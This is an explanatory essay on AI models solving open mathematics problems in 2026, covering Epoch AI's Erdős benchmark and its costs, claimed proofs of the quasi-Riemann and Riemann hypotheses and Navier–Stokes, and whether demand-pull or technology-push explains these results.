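AI companies announce their successes but seldom their failures, so it is hard to tell how often the models succeed. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a more controlled test. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

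Five models each made one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help, and had to write their proofs in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the cost of every success:

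| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts cost little, but Epoch spent more than $220,000 on all attempts, including the failures, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. It made 172 attempts at other problems and solved none of them.

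Problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest number, N, could be in a set of n numbers. Doubling each time gives N = 2ⁿ/2, and by 2026 mathematicians had found sets with N at about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the ratio N/2ⁿ could never fall below some fixed positive value, and he offered $500 for an answer. Astra proved that the ratio can be as small as you like if n is large enough.

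Requiring Lean may make the models seem weaker than they are. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points, in an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, largely because it had to include a derivation of an earlier theorem that mathematicians could cite. The results also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's running list, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), had solutions to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release.

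### OpenAI's manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

That release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts by a model that OpenAI had not yet made public. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, in 372 groups. If each group covers one problem, OpenAI published results for about one problem in 11. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

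Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. OpenAI withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat OpenAI's claims about solving problems in one attempt as unverified until they can use the model.

People can still check the proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to decide whether the result is new or interesting. For results without a Lean version, they also have to check the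 argument, and some of the papers are barely readable.

Mathematicians have examined one of the results especially closely. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, which would settle how far the number of primes below x can stray from a standard estimate. The answer depends on where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. If none of these zeros has a real part (the first of the two numbers that give its position) above θ, then, leaving aside smaller factors,

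error in the count ≲ x^θ

The full hypothesis implies that θ is 1/2. Nobody had previously proved any fixed value below 1. OpenAI claims 7/8 in one manuscript and the weaker 11/12 in another. For primes below 10⁸⁰, a θ of 7/8 limits the error to around 10⁷⁰, whereas a θ of 1/2 would limit it to around 10⁴⁰.

Mathematicians call any such bound the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). The proof combines known ideas, including techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech had developed. By late October, Dunn believed the 11/12 proof was correct, according to the newsletter writer kwnorton (*A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, 2026).

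On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and no person yet fully understands it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day, after running several independent checkers. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work towards a promising combination of ideas, and that Claude then went beyond him.

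As the blogger thezvi points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a test of advanced AI for decades, so it is much harder to argue that AI companies chose it because it happened to be easy for a model. One could make that objection to the earlier results. Forecasters had not expected a proof so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve even one more problem of this rank by the end of the year.

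### What the Millennium Prizes paid for

Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, has offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) describes them as classic questions that have resisted solution over the years. This looks like demand-pull, because a funder chose the problems and set a prize for each.

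But the prize money can hardly have motivated OpenAI. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to another of the seven Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. It asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down when the flow starts out smooth, and OpenAI's model found that they can. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company says it spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium problems. If an attempt at one problem costs $3 million and the prize is $1 million, the expected return, p·V − C, is negative even when success is certain. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI also said it would not claim the prize.

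The prize is also slow and uncertain. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026), the institute may also share the credit with anyone whose earlier work was crucial. The institute has not decided what to do about Alpöge's proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

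OpenAI says it tried its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Decades of failed attempts by mathematicians had not prompted a company to spend millions on these problems, but a rival's reported success did, presumably because it made success seem more likely and because OpenAI did not want to fall behind. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing for the problem. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies the allegations.

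Publicity was probably worth far more to the companies than the prize. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and reportedly hoped for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. A famous proof that raised that valuation by 0.01 per cent would add $140 million. Anthropic's shares began trading in the week that Alpöge announced his proof. The possible gain explains why a company might want such a proof, but there is no evidence that either proof affected what investors paid.

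The Clay Institute may still have influenced which problems the companies chose. People outside mathematics learned from its list which problems were important, so a company that solved one could expect newspapers to report it. The medals for English farm machinery worked similarly and attracted inventors more effectively than cash did.

### When a system built for something else solves the problem

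Mathematicians had wanted an answer to Erdős's first problem since 1931, and OpenAI's general model Astra eventually supplied one. Demand-pull does not explain why Astra exists, because OpenAI would have built it even if Erdős had never asked the question. Demand-pull does help explain AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind would not have built if biologists had already known the shapes of proteins.

Companies paid for Astra because they wanted models that could write programs and reason through long tasks, and the same abilities turned out to work on mathematics. Their demand helps explain why the model exists, but they were not paying for theorems. Counting their money as demand for theorems would use the word "demand" too broadly, in the way that Mowery and Rosenberg objected to.

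Choosing a problem and paying to run the model on it is a separate, later decision. A battery company that buys computing time to work on its worst bottleneck is responding to demand, even though the model came from technology-push. OpenAI chose the Millennium problems deliberately too, but it probably wanted to demonstrate its model. OpenAI also chose the 4,000 problems, but which ones got answers depended on what the model could do, not on how much mathematicians wanted the answers.

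Technology-push can also create demand by lowering the price. At Epoch's success rate of about 3 per cent and $300 an attempt, it makes sense to try a problem if the answer is worth more than

$300 / 0.03 = $10,000

Nobody would design and train an AI system just to answer a question worth $20,000 to a university department. But once other customers have paid for the development of a general system, the department can afford to try it on that question.
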